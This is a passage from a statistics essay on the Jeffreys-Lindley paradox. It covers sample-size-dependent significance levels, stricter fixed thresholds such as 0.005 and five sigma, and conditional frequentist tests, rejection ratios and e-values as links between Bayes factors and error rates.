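where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The example is a trial of a drug for restless legs syndrome with 64 patients in each arm, which has to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. A conventional one-sided α of 0.025 gives a β of 0.19. If a false positive costs three times as much as a false negative, the best choice is an α of 0.036 and a β of 0.15, which is slightly more lenient than the convention. With ten times as many patients, the same weights would bring both error rates below one in 100,000. A conventional α is close to the best choice in this trial because the planners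 picked a sample size to suit it.

### From Jeffreys to Pericchi and Pereira

Jeffreys already made the frequentist case for a rising cutoff in the 1930s. In 1938 he wrote that nobody had to accept a fixed percentage of what Neyman and Pearson called errors of the first kind, and that moving the limit further out would reduce them. A year later he considered a world in which half of all suggested parameters are really needed and their values are spread as his prior assumes. The total number of mistakes of both kinds is then smallest when the cutoff is set where the Bayes factor is 1. He did not claim that the actual world was like this, but he argued that other frequencies would change the Bayes factor only by an amount that does not depend on n, so a fixed p-value limit could not give the fewest mistakes whatever the frequencies were.

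Lindley was still a frequentist when he reached the weighted sum in 1953, building on the work of Abraham Wald, who had turned Neyman and Pearson's theory into a general theory of decisions. Lindley found that the cutoff of a test that minimises the weighted sum has to rise with n, "although very slowly", and noted that Jeffreys's test behaved the same way.

Jeffreys discussed the agreement in a published comment. The logarithm of n in his own test allowed for selecting the best-fitting value after seeing the data, while in Lindley's it reflected the cost of installing a new industrial plant when the benefit would be small. Jeffreys explained that the two were bound to look alike because the calculation uses only the product of each action's benefit and the prior probability. Lindley replied that his ideas on inference were "much closer to Professor Jeffreys' than I had thought". Lindley's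 article on the paradox appeared four years later.

Egon Pearson, whose work with Neyman had made the fixed α standard, commented on the same paper. He considered a true difference of 0.4 and a sample that grows from 20 to 100 observations, and asked whether one might give up some of the added power to reduce the risk of rejecting a true null. If σ = 1, a two-sided 5% test detects this difference 43% of the time with 20 observations and 98% of the time with 100. Raising the cutoff to 2.16 in the larger sample reduces α to 3.1% and still leaves a power of 97%. Pearson called lowering α as n increases a "quite legitimate" device, and admitted that users of the standard theory might not have thought of it. A frequentist who adopts the proposal therefore keeps Neyman and Pearson's theory and gives up only the habit of using the same α for every test.

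Others came to similar conclusions over the next two decades. Erich Lehmann, who wrote the standard textbook on Neyman and Pearson's theory, argued in 1958 that researchers should consider the attainable power when choosing the significance level. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1960 that α and β should be equal, which for a normal mean and one fixed alternative amounts to giving them equal weights. In 1966 the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield minimised a weighted sum of α and β and showed that the same rule holds for trials that can stop early. He was arguing against what he called the α-postulate, the assumption that the evidence is equally strong against all hypotheses rejected at the same level.

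Morris DeGroot brought the idea into a general textbook in 1975. He called minimising the weighted sum more reasonable than fixing α, but gave the proof only for two exact hypotheses. Pericchi and Pereira's article, published in final form in 2016, extended the proof to averaged error rates and so to the two-sided tests in which the paradox usually arises. They describe the result as a compromise that combines a frequentist criterion with a Bayesian test statistic.

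### Must α change with the experiment?

Pearson thought a frequentist may lower α in a large sample, but Lindley, Cornfield and Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, thought that consistency requires it. Their argument is easiest to follow by imagining that someone tosses a coin to choose between two experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has a crude instrument and a precise one. If the effect is real, it has a known size, equal to one standard error on the crude instrument and five on the precise one. The laboratory can use a one-sided α of 0.05 with both, or 0.095 with the crude instrument and 0.005 with the precise one.

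| α (crude, precise) | β, crude | β, precise | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05 | 0.740 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.370 |
| 0.095, 0.005 | 0.622 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.315 |

The unequal levels give the same rate of false rejections and miss fewer real effects. The stricter level barely reduces the power of the test with the precise instrument, because the effect is so easy to detect. Having fewer false rejections there lets the laboratory use a looser level with the crude instrument, which makes that test more powerful.

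On the crude instrument, a result exactly at the 5% cutoff is 3.1 times as probable if the effect is real as if there is no effect. On the precise instrument, such a result is 72 times as probable if there is no effect. A laboratory that uses 5% throughout therefore ignores moderate evidence for the effect on the crude instrument and rejects the null despite strong evidence for it on the precise one. For an average α of 0.05, average β is lowest when both instruments use the same likelihood ratio, about 2.2, as the cutoff.

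Lindley and Savage generalised the argument to every choice between tests of two exact hypotheses. They represented each test by its pair of error rates, (α, β). If someone likes two pairs equally well, letting a fair coin choose between them should be just as good, and the coin gives error rates halfway between the two. Grieve reports that equally good pairs must therefore lie on parallel straight lines, so the person ranks tests by aα + bβ with a constant a/b. Someone who insists on α = 0.05 for every instrument does not have a constant a/b. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, in *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, treat this as a form of incoherence, because acting on such preferences can lead a person into bets that lose money whatever happens. They measure how fast the losses mount, which separates slight inconsistencies from gross ones.

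The usual reply comes from David Cox, who used a similar example of two instruments in 1958. Once the coin has landed, the laboratory knows which instrument it used, and only that experiment matters for interpreting the result. If it used the precise instrument, the power of the crude one is irrelevant, and so is the average over both.

Cox's point is convincing as an account of what a particular result means, but it does not justify using 5% for both instruments. A laboratory that considers only the precise instrument can still choose an α of 0.005 and report that as the error rate of the experiment it performed. Anyone who uses the likelihood-ratio cutoff of 2.2 will also reach the same decision whether or not they knew that another instrument was available. Neyman and Pearson's followers cannot easily dismiss the averages either, since they justify their tests by long-run error rates,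 and over a career the long run includes experiments of very different precision.

In *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, Birnbaum (1977) makes the deeper objection that deciding to do something, such as put a batch of lamps on the market, is different from deciding that the evidence supports a hypothesis. He accepts that averaging errors may suit the lamp manufacturer, but denies that it suits a scientist who wants to report evidence.

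Birnbaum's example is a geneticist who must determine which of two chromosomes carries a gene. Birnbaum would be indifferent between tests with error rates (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but would prefer (0.05, 0.05) to either. By Lindley and Savage's argument, he should be indifferent among all three, because tossing a coin between the first two also gives average error rates of (0.05, 0.05). He prefers the third test because it guarantees strong evidence whatever the result. A rejection by that test is 19 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, whereas a rejection by the (0.1, 0) test is only ten times as probable. Tossing a coin therefore risks producing weaker evidence, and the average error rates don't reflect that risk.

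Two Bayesians answered him the same year. John Pratt, in *Decisions as statistical evidence and Birnbaum's confidence concept*, pointed out that Lindley and Savage had worked within the formal framework that Neyman and Pearson had chosen. Lindley, in *The distinction between inference and decision*, replied that the data contribute to an inference, and therefore to any decision, only through the likelihood function. On that view, a test's error rates add nothing to the evidence once the result is known.

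Birnbaum's objection shows that a scientist can reasonably care about more than the average number of errors, but he did not offer it as a defence of the 5% level. He acknowledged that a researcher cannot use either his own concept of evidence or Neyman and Pearson's theory to choose between error rates of (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01). His minimum requirement was that a method should seldom find strong evidence against a true hypothesis and find it much more often against a false one. The 5% test on the precise instrument meets that requirement, with a 5% chance of rejecting a true null and a 99.96% chance of rejecting a false one. Yet it rejects the null on some results that are 72 times as probable under the null as under the alternative.

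## How should the significance level fall as the sample grows?

A researcher who lowers α by minimising the weighted error sum has to choose weights and say which effects count. Several statisticians have proposed practical rules that require less input. All of them make α smaller in larger samples, but they can give different answers about whether the same result is significant. Other researchers prefer a single stricter level for every study, such as 0.005 or the five-sigma threshold of particle physics.

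### Good's standardised p-value

Jack Good kept the usual levels and adjusted the p-value instead. His rule of thumb converts a p-value from n observations into a roughly equivalent one for a sample of 100:

standardised p = p·√(n/100), with a maximum of ½

The correction requires only p and n. A p-value of 0.05 stays at 0.05 when n = 100, rises to 0.16 at n = 1,000 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at n = 10,000. In samples smaller than 100, the correction lowers the p-value, so 0.05 from 25 observations becomes 0.025.

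The square root makes Good's standardised value roughly proportional to the Bayes factor. With τ = σ and a large sample, BF01 is about √n·exp(−z²/2), and p is about 0.8·exp(−z²/2)/z. Good's standardised value is therefore roughly 0.08·BF01/z, and z changes slowly by comparison.

But a standardised p-value can still be significant at the 5% level when the Bayes factor does not favour the alternative. At n = 10,000 and z = 3, p is 0.0027 and the standardised value is 0.027, yet the Bayes factor is 1.1, so the data favour neither hypothesis. This happens because Good takes n = 100 as his standard, and at that size p = 0.05 already gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 for the null. Applying the 5% level to standardised p-values is therefore just as lenient in larger samples. Cousins notes that the rule does not seem to have attracted a following.

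### Rules that hold the Bayes factor steady

María-Eglée Pérez and Luis Pericchi asked in 2014 how fast α must fall for a just-significant result to keep the same Bayes factor. Pericchi and Perez (2017), in *Converting P-Values in Adaptive Robust Lower Bounds of Posterior Probabilities*, give their answer for a single parameter as

α(n) = α₀ · √(n₀(ln n₀ + c)) / √(n(ln n + c))

Here n₀ is the size of a reference experiment, α₀ is the significance level that suits it, and c is the square of the corresponding cutoff for z, or 3.84 at the 5% level. The rule raises the squared cutoff by about ln(n/n₀). If 5% is right for ten observations, α should be 0.0135 at n = 100, 0.0038 at n = 1,000 and 0.0011 at n = 10,000. In the running example, results exactly at these levels have Bayes factors of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.48, so the rule keeps the Bayes factor at the cutoff nearly constant, as its inventors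 intended.

The user has to supply the reference experiment, ideally one planned with a chosen α and β for an effect that matters. This choice strongly affects α. If 5% is the right level for 100 observations rather than ten, α at n = 10,000 is 0.0040, and a result with z = 3 becomes significant.

Jesper Wulff and Luke Taylor ask for the Bayes factor directly. The user of their software, documented by Wulff and Taylor (2023), in *Set Alpha Based on Sample Size Using Bayes Factors*, states the smallest BF10 that a significant result should have. If B is that target, their default rule amounts to

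α(n) = 2Φ(−√(ln n + 2·ln B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They suggest B = 1 to avoid the paradox, 3 for moderate evidence and 10 for strong evidence. At n = 1,000 these targets give levels of 0.0086, 0.0025 and 0.0007. A target of 1 at n = 10,000 puts the cutoff for z at 3.035, the same as minimising α + β with τ = σ. The match is no accident, since B does the work of the ratio a/b in the weighted sum.

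The level also depends on the prior. The 2026 guide to the CRAN package *alphaN* compares the default prior with a "moment" prior, which treats effects near zero as implausible. For B = 3 and n = 10,000, α is 0.00073 under the default prior and 0.00002 under the moment prior. The moment prior makes α fall faster because a small observed effect is stronger evidence against an alternative that predicts larger effects.

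In *Justify Your Alpha*, Maximilian Maier and Daniël Lakens offer a similar rule, which lowers α until a significant result no longer favours the null under a Cauchy prior. The CRAN manual *Justifying Alpha Levels for Hypothesis Tests* lists the user's inputs as the group sizes, the scale of the prior and the desired strength of evidence. For two groups of 300 people, a prior scale of 0.707 and a target Bayes factor of 1, α is about 0.027.

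Michael Naaman's almost sure tests (2016) lower α faster than 1/n, for example as 1/n^1.1, so that they make only finitely many errors as the sample grows indefinitely. Carlos Pereira's colleagues choose a cutoff for a Bayesian measure of evidence, instead of a p-value, by minimising a weighted sum of the two error probabilities. In *Adaptative significance levels in normal mean hypothesis testing*, one such cutoff falls from 0.41 at n = 10 to 0.03 at n = 1,000.

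### Levels for a planned effect

Grieve's formula calculates the best α for detecting one planned effect from the size of that effect, the sample size and ω, the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. Researchers can also use it to choose the sample size. In the restless legs syndrome trial, with ω = 3, keeping the weighted average of the two error rates below 5% requires 78 patients per arm instead of 64. The best error rates are then α = 0.028 and β = 0.113.

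Grieve and Rosalind Walley extended the formula to a Bayesian analysis, in which a trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit is at least 1 − α. Their prior is centred on the planned effect δ and carries as much information as n₀ patients per arm. With n₁ patients per arm in the trial, f = n₀/(n₀ + n₁), Z₀ = √(n₀/2)·δ/σ and a planned effect of θ standard errors, the best level is

α = Φ(√(1 − f)·(−θ/2 − ln(ω)/θ) − √f·Z₀)

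For the original trial of 64 patients per arm, a prior worth two patients per arm changes the best level from 0.036 to 0.031. A prior worth 32 patients per arm would lower it to 0.004. The observed difference needed for success and both error rates stay the same, because an optimistic prior also makes a high posterior probability easier to reach, which exactly offsets the lower level. The Bayesian and the frequentist therefore agree on every possible result, but only because the optimisation removes the prior's influence on the decision.

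Maier and Lakens's other approach also works with a planned effect. Their software, described in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025), either minimises the combined error rate or balances the two rates. For Grieve's trial, balancing the weighted rates so that 3α = β gives α = 0.044 and β = 0.131. The weighted sum 3α + β is then 0.263, just above the minimum of 0.260.

### One result, different verdicts

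The table applies these rules to the running example. The fourth column shows whether each rule rejects the null at n = 10,000 and z = 3, where p = 0.0027. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true mean of 0.025σ at that sample size. Grieve's levels and the five-sigma level are one-sided.

| Rule | α at n = 100 | α at n = 10,000 | Rejects at z = 3? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 71% |
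| Grieve, planned effect 0.05σ, ω = 1 | 0.40 | 0.0062 | Yes | 50% |
| Good, standardised p below 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | Yes | 38% |
| Fixed 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | Yes | 38% |
| Pérez and Pericchi, 5% at n₀ = 100 | 0.05 | 0.0040 | Yes | 35% |
| Maier and Lakens, Cauchy scale 0.707 | 0.033 | 0.0027 | Barely | 31% |
| Wulff and Taylor, B = 1 | 0.032 | 0.0024 | No | 30% |
| Pérez and Pericchi, 5% at n₀ = 10 | 0.0135 | 0.0011 | No | 22% |
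| Wulff and Taylor, B = 3 | 0.0091 | 0.0007 | No | 19% |
| Five sigma | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | No | Under 1% |
| Grieve, planned effect 0.2σ, ω = 1 | 0.16 | below 10⁻²² | No | 0% |

The rules of Good, of Pérez and Pericchi, of Wulff and Taylor, and of Maier and Lakens lower α at nearly the same rate as the sample grows. They differ mainly in how strict α is to begin with, which sample size cannot determine. Grieve's rule is different because it tests the null against only one effect size, the one the researcher plans for. At z = 3, the researcher therefore keeps the null if the planned effect is 0.2σ but rejects it if the planned effect is 0.05σ.

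The rate also depends on the kind of test. *Bayes Risk for Goodness of Fit Tests* (2026) considers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample's whole distribution with a hypothesised one. The best α for this test falls roughly as 1/n, to about 0.0001 at n = 10,000.

### The case for 0.005

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and more than 70 colleagues proposed a simpler reform, which was to lower the default threshold for claiming a new discovery from 0.05 to 0.005. Their argument rests largely on bounds that relate p-values to Bayes factors, like the one Berger and Sellke proved in 1987.

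Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a particularly simple bound in 2001. If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it is false, small p-values are more common, which they described with the density ξ·p^(ξ−1) for some ξ between 0 and 1. The data favour the alternative most when ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting this value gives

BF01 ≥ −e·p·ln p

for any p below 1/e, or about 0.37. At p = 0.05 the bound is 0.41, so the evidence against the null is at most 2.5 to one. At p = 0.005 it can reach 14 to one. With even prior odds, the null keeps a probability of at least 29% in the first case and 6.7% in the second.

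Benjamin and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors for particular alternatives. One alternative sets the true effect, with equal probability in either direction, at the size a 5% test would have 75% power to detect. The Bayes factor against the null is then about 2.7 to one at p = 0.05 and 25 to one at p = 0.005. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017), objects that they label this Bayes factor "power", a word that already means something else.

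Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) had earlier suggested judging a test by the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one. With even prior odds and 80% power, these are 16 to 1 at the 0.05 level and 160 to 1 at the 0.005 level. If instead only one in eleven tested effects is real, and the tests detect every real one, a third of the significant results are false at the 0.05 level, compared with about 5% at the 0.005 level. Keeping 80% power at the stricter level takes about 70% more observations.

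These are good reasons to distrust a result that barely reaches 5%, but a stricter fixed threshold only moves the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox to larger samples. The bound does not depend on n and, like any minimum Bayes factor, can never favour the null. With τ = σ, the Bayes factor for a just-significant result reaches 1 when n is close to exp(z²). This happens at n = 42 for the 5% level, about 2,600 for 0.005 and about 50,000 for 0.001. A result just significant at 0.005 favours the null by 1.9 to one at n = 10,000 and by 19 to one at a million.

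A threshold of 0.005 can also be too strict for small samples. With ten observations, a result at p = 0.005 has a Bayes factor of 11 to 1 against the null, while the test that minimises α + β would use an α of about 0.10.

Pericchi and Pérez added the sample size to the bound. For one parameter, they multiply −e·p·ln p by

√(2πn/(e²(z² + ln n)))

At n = 10,000 and z = 3 this gives 0.94, close to the exact Bayes factor of 1.1. The formula is better understood as an approximation for priors about as wide as σ, although Pericchi and Perez still call it a lower bound. A normal prior only 2.8 standard errors wide would give a Bayes factor of 0.055 for the same data.

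In 2018, Lakens and colleagues replied to Benjamin's group that researchers should choose and justify a level for each study and stop using the term "statistically significant". Grieve leans towards this proposal because a single level does not reflect the context of each study. With ω = 3, the best level for his trial is about seven times 0.005. But justifying the level deals with the paradox only if researchers take the sample size into account.

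### Why particle physicists use five sigma

Particle physicists have long used a much stricter fixed significance level. By convention, they claim a discovery only when an excess is at least five standard errors above what the null hypothesis predicts. If the null is true, the one-sided probability of such an excess is about 3 in 10 million.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the convention to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Experimenters were looking for new particles as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that they produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would create about three four-sigma bumps a year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley used a computer program that hid a real histogram among a hundred simulated ones.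 The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own.

Cousins adds that the threshold gave crude protection against mistakes in modelling the detector. Lyons (2013) points out in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* that if systematic errors dominate and are twice as large as physicists estimated, a five-sigma effect is really a 2.5-sigma effect, with a p-value about 20,000 times as large.

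Neither danger goes away when the sample is small, so physicists have little reason to relax the threshold for a small experiment. They also have less need than other researchers to raise it for a large one. In the running formula, a four-sigma result favours the null only if the prior is more than about 3,000 standard errors wide. Cousins finds experiments with priors wide enough to reverse a four-sigma result. With τ = σ, reversing a five-sigma result would take about 72 billion observations.

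The paradox can still arise with a more definite alternative. Lyons imagines an experiment in which the expected number of events is one under the null and ten under the alternative, and ten are observed. This is a five-sigma excess, and the data are over a million times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The experiment then runs ten times as long, so the expected counts rise to 10 and 100. Observing 31 events is again a five-sigma excess, but now the data are about 100 million times as probable under the null as under the alternative.

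Lyons concludes that the p-value required for a discovery should fall as data accumulate, but sees no obvious way to arrange this. One difficulty, Cousins points out, is that the precision of a physics measurement often does not correspond to any natural sample size. An experiment at the Stanford accelerator in 1978 scattered about ten billion electrons and found a left-right asymmetry of one part in 10,000. The statistical and systematic uncertainties were each about 10% of the effect. A hundred times as many electrons would have reduced the statistical uncertainty to 1%, but the total only from about 14% to 10%. A rule that counted electrons would have treated the larger experiment as far more informative than it was. For the original ten billion electrons, Wulff and Taylor's rule with B = 1 requires 4.8 sigma, close to the 5 sigma that physicists require for a discovery.

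Physicists do vary their standards for reasons other than sample size. Cousins regards the automatic use of five sigma as a myth, and thinks that experienced physicists also weigh their prior beliefs, the size of the effect and the consequences of being wrong. Lyons suggested three sigma for a process that the standard theory predicts, five for the Higgs boson and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. Grosso and colleagues want to keep five sigma but apply it after correcting for all the places where physicists looked for a signal. In the search for the Higgs boson, this correction reduced one team's result from 5.9 to 5.1 sigma. Grosso and colleagues acknowledge that accepting a lower threshold for a predicted process is ultimately a Bayesian judgement, even when physicists express it in frequentist language.

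### What a falling level costs

Lowering α in large samples means missing more small effects that are real. With 1,000 observations and a true mean of 0.1σ, a test using Wulff and Taylor's rule with B = 3 has a power of 55%, compared with about 89% for a 5% test. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,540 observations under the rule and 785 with the 5% test. Missing an effect this small may be acceptable for a drug, if an effect of 0.1σ would not help patients. It is harder to accept in physics, where the tiny asymmetry at Stanford confirmed a theory that won a Nobel Prize the next year.

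Sample size is ambiguous outside physics too. Patients in the same hospital or pupils in the same class resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent person would. In an example on CRAN, allowing for such clusters doubles the standard error, so 237 observations are worth only 59 independent ones. Using 59 as the sample size raises the significance level from 0.019 to 0.043 when B = 1. In a more extreme case, an old counterexample by the statistician David Findley, the i-th observation carries only 1/i as much information as the first. Ten thousand observations are then worth about ten like the first, and the same rule gives 0.13 instead of 0.0024. *Increasing the Replicability for Linear Models via Adaptive Significance Levels* (2020) develops a version of Pérez and Pericchi's rule that lowers α much more slowly in such cases.

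Flexible rules also let researchers choose a convenient setting after seeing the data. Suppose a study of 1,000 people gives p = 0.01. Wulff and Taylor's default prior with B = 1 sets α at 0.0086, so the result is not significant. A prior they offer for balancing the two error rates sets α at 0.024, even with the stricter target of B = 3, which makes the same result significant. Researchers who reject the null whenever either setting allows it have a real type I error rate of 0.024, whichever level they report. The current version of the software can produce a report listing every setting, which researchers can file before they collect data. Filing it fixes the error rate in advance, but two teams that file different settings can still reach opposite conclusions from the same p-value and sample size.

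## Can one number serve as both a Bayesian result and an error rate?

A well-chosen significance level determines when to reject a hypothesis, but it does not measure how strong a particular result is. A frequentist who tests at α = 0.05 reports an error rate of 0.05 whether z is 2 or 10. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, compares what the three men would have reported about ten observations with z = 2.3. Fisher would give a p-value of 0.021, Neyman an error rate of 0.05, and Jeffreys a posterior probability of 0.28 for the null. At z = 2.9, Fisher's number drops to 0.0037 and Jeffreys's to 0.11, while Neyman's stays at 0.05. Berger proposes an error rate that varies with the data and equals Jeffreys's posterior probability.

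### Error rates for similar data

The proposal relies on conditioning, which means calculating an error rate only over outcomes that resemble the one observed. In Berger's illustration, each of two measurements is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If they differ, their average is exactly right. If they agree, one can only guess the direction of the error, and the guess is right half the time. This method is right 75% of the time over all samples, but nobody who sees two different measurements should report 75%. A frequentist can report 100% when they differ and 50% when they agree, and these reports still average 75% in the long run.

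The conditional test of two exact hypotheses has four steps:

1. Calculate the usual p-value for the null, p0, and a second p-value, p1, that treats the alternative as the hypothesis under test.
2. Reject the null if p0 is no larger than p1, and accept it otherwise.
3. Use the larger p-value to measure the strength of the evidence, and group all outcomes that share the same value into one stratum.
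4. Within the stratum that contains the actual result, calculate how often the test makes an error.

Suppose that five observations have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 (the null) or 1, and that the sample mean is 0.74. The test rejects the null. The only other outcome in the stratum is a sample mean of 0.26, because both lie 0.26 from the mean that the test accepts. If the null is true, a sample mean of 0.74 is 0.30 times as probable as one of 0.26, so the test wrongly rejects the null in 0.30/1.30, or 23%, of the samples in this stratum.

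The Bayes factor BF01 at 0.74 is also 0.30, and this match is general. If the null is true, p0 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the accepting outcome in each stratum has a density of 1. The rejecting outcome would have a density of 1 if the alternative were true, and under the null its density is BF01 times that. The same reasoning with the hypotheses exchanged gives the error rate for acceptance:

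error probability when rejecting the null = BF01/(1 + BF01)

error probability when accepting the null = 1/(1 + BF01)

With even prior odds, each conditional error rate equals the posterior probability of the hypothesis the test rejected. Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994) proved this for two exact hypotheses in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test*. The equivalence holds even if nobody fully specified when the experiment would stop.

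In a published comment on Berger, Pericchi applied the conditional test to a version of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. The mean is again 0 or 1, and the result always just reaches one-sided significance at the 5% level, so the ordinary test always rejects the null and gives an error probability of 0.05. With five observations, the conditional test also rejects the null, but with an error probability of 0.23. With ten it still rejects, and the error probability rises to 0.45. With 15 it accepts the null, and with 25 it accepts with an error probability of 0.01.

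### The paradox under the conditional test

*Unified Frequentist and Bayesian Testing of a Precise Hypothesis* (Berger, Boukai and Wang, 1997) extended the method to a point null against an alternative with many possible effects, as in the drug trial. It replaces the second exact hypothesis with the Bayesian's marginal likelihood. At n = 10,000 and z = 1.96, with τ = σ, p0 is 0.05 and p1 is 0.016, so the test accepts the null. BF01 is 14.7, so the reported error probability is 1/(1 + 14.7), or about 0.06, which is also the posterior probability of the alternative for a Bayesian with even prior odds.

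But the two can still disagree about the decision. The rule in step 2 equalises the overall rates of the two errors, and in this example it rejects the null when z is above 2.35. The Bayes factor favours the null until z reaches 3.03. At z = 2.5, the conditional test would therefore reject the null and give an 81% probability that the rejection is wrong. The 1994 article avoided such results with a no-decision region, made up of the strata where the decision and the Bayes factor conflict. Here it runs from z = 2.25 to z = 3.03. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) uses this three-way choice between rejecting, accepting and making no decision.

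Berger later preferred to drop the region for simplicity, arguing that data in it would be very inconclusive anyway. That is doubtful in large samples, since the Bayes factor in this region goes up to 7.9 in favour of the null. But results rarely fall in the region. They do so 2.2% of the time when the null is true and 0.6% of the time when the effect is drawn from the prior.

### Who chooses the strata?

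The reported error probability depends on which outcomes the statistician groups together. Subhash Lele, another commentator on Berger, asked how to choose among the many possible measures of evidence and why Berger used p-values instead of the likelihood ratio.

How the results are grouped matters a great deal in the running example. Sorting by p-values puts z = 1.96, which favours the null by 15 to one, in the same stratum as z = 6.27, which favours the alternative by more than three million to one. If the statistician instead groups results whose Bayes factors are equally strong in opposite directions, z = 1.96 shares its stratum with z = 3.82, which favours the alternative by 15 to one. Averaged over the same prior, the probability of wrongly accepting the null within this stratum is 66%. Both this figure and the 6% from sorting by p-values are correct conditional error rates for the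 same data and the same decision.

Berger defends the p-value strata by showing that several other choices give odd results. For example, a method proposed by Jack Kiefer gives an error probability close to zero when the likelihood ratio is only about 2. Berger adds that his own strata can never give counterintuitive answers, because they must match objective Bayesian probabilities. This will reassure a Bayesian, but a frequentist may agree with Lele that Berger starts from the Bayesian answer and modifies the frequentist method to match it.

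The second difficulty is that the probability of a type II error depends on the true effect. The 6% in the running example is therefore an average over the possible effects, weighted by the prior and by how probable each effect makes the stratum. The conditional probability of wrongly accepting the null is 99% if the true mean is 0.025σ, but below one in 10,000 if it is 0.06σ. Berger regards the option of reporting the average as an advantage, because it answers Fisher's complaint that power functions are hard to use. But the average is an error rate only for someone who accepts the prior as a weighting of effects. The conditional type I error rate doesn't have this problem, because the null is a single value.

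Deborah Mayo objected in the same discussion that Berger had changed the meaning of "error probability". Neyman wanted to keep the rate of false rejections small whatever the prior probabilities were. Berger's principle requires only that reported error rates match actual ones on average, so a test can satisfy it while rejecting a hypothesis with a reported error probability of 50%. Such a report is accurate, but the test does not provide the control over false rejections that Neyman and Pearson promised.

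Michael Lavine raised a problem that affects Bayes factors in general. His client was comparing three hypotheses about how a plant inherits a trait. The data fitted the second hypothesis best and the third worst, and those two together formed a natural category. The second hypothesis alone gets more support against the first than "the second or the third" does, even though the combined hypothesis must be true whenever the second is. This happens because the combined hypothesis averages a good fit with a bad one. Lavine concluded that the method would not satisfy subjective Bayesians either, since they assign one set of probabilities to the three hypotheses and do not change it when the hypotheses are regrouped.

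### The rejection ratio

In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri and colleagues connect the Bayes factor to error rates without using strata. Before an experiment, they calculate the rejection ratio, which is power divided by α. It equals the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one when the prior odds are even. After the experiment, they use the Bayes factor BF10 instead.

In an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand, 74 of 8,198 people on placebo became infected, compared with 51 of 8,197 who received the vaccine. The test had a power of 0.45 at a one-sided α of 0.05, so the rejection ratio (power divided by α) was 9. The result was z = 2.06 (p = 0.02). A prior based on the study team's expectations gives a Bayes factor of 4.0 in favour of an effect, and no prior can give more than 8.35. The rejection ratio therefore overstates the evidence in this result, although it would understate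 the evidence in a result of z = 3, for which the Bayes factor is 35.

The two ratios are linked by an average. Let R be the set of results that lead to rejection, f0 the density of the data under the null, and m1 the marginal likelihood of the alternative. Among false rejections, the average Bayes factor is

(1/α) · ∫R [m1(x)/f0(x)] · f0(x) dx = (1/α) · ∫R m1(x) dx = average power/α

Bayarri and colleagues conclude that the Bayes factor is just as frequentist as the rejection ratio, and that it is better to report because it distinguishes weak results from strong ones.

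In large samples, however, this long-run average has little practical use. At n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the rejection ratio in the running example is 19.7, yet a result at z = 1.96 favours the null by almost 15 to one. About 95% of false rejections have a Bayes factor that favours the null. More than 95% of that average comes from values of z beyond 6 in either direction, which a true null produces about twice in a billion samples, so a researcher could report Bayes factors for a whole career without their average coming close to the rejection ratio.

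### Bayes factors as e-values

A more useful guarantee limits how often a Bayes factor can be badly misleading. It comes from the theory of e-values, which Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen developed into a general method of testing in *Safe Testing* (2019). An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. It is like the payout on a one-unit bet against the null that has no expected profit if the null is true, so a large payout is evidence against the null.

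For a point null and a proper prior, BF10 is an e-value, because its expected value under the null is

∫ [m1(x)/f0(x)] · f0(x) dx = ∫ m1(x) dx = 1

The last step requires a prior with a total probability of 1, so it fails for a flat prior over all means. With a prior that meets this requirement, BF10 reaches any value k with probability at most 1/k. If it reached k more often, those results alone would push the average above 1.

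The limit also holds for a researcher who checks the Bayes factor after every observation and stops as soon as it reaches k. Each sequence of data on which this researcher would stop is at least k times as probable under the alternative, averaged over its prior, as under the null. Only one of these sequences can occur, so their probabilities under the alternative add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under the null therefore add up to at most 1/k. The general form of this result is called Ville's inequality.

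A safe test at α = 0.05 rejects the null when the e-value reaches 1/α = 20. The table shows how large z must be for BF10 to reach 20 in the running example, and how often a true null produces such a result in a single test at that sample size.

| n | z needed for BF10 = 20 | Chance under a true null |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.04 | 0.24% |
| 100 | 3.27 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 3.59 | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 3.90 | 0.010% |
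| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 0.0009% |

The 5% bound is thus very cautious for a single test, partly because it also has to cover people who test after every observation. At n = 10,000, the actual error rate is about one in 10,000. This caution gives the safe test low power. If the true mean is 0.025σ, the safe test detects it 8% of the time, compared with 71% for the ordinary 5% test and 30% for the test that minimises α + β.

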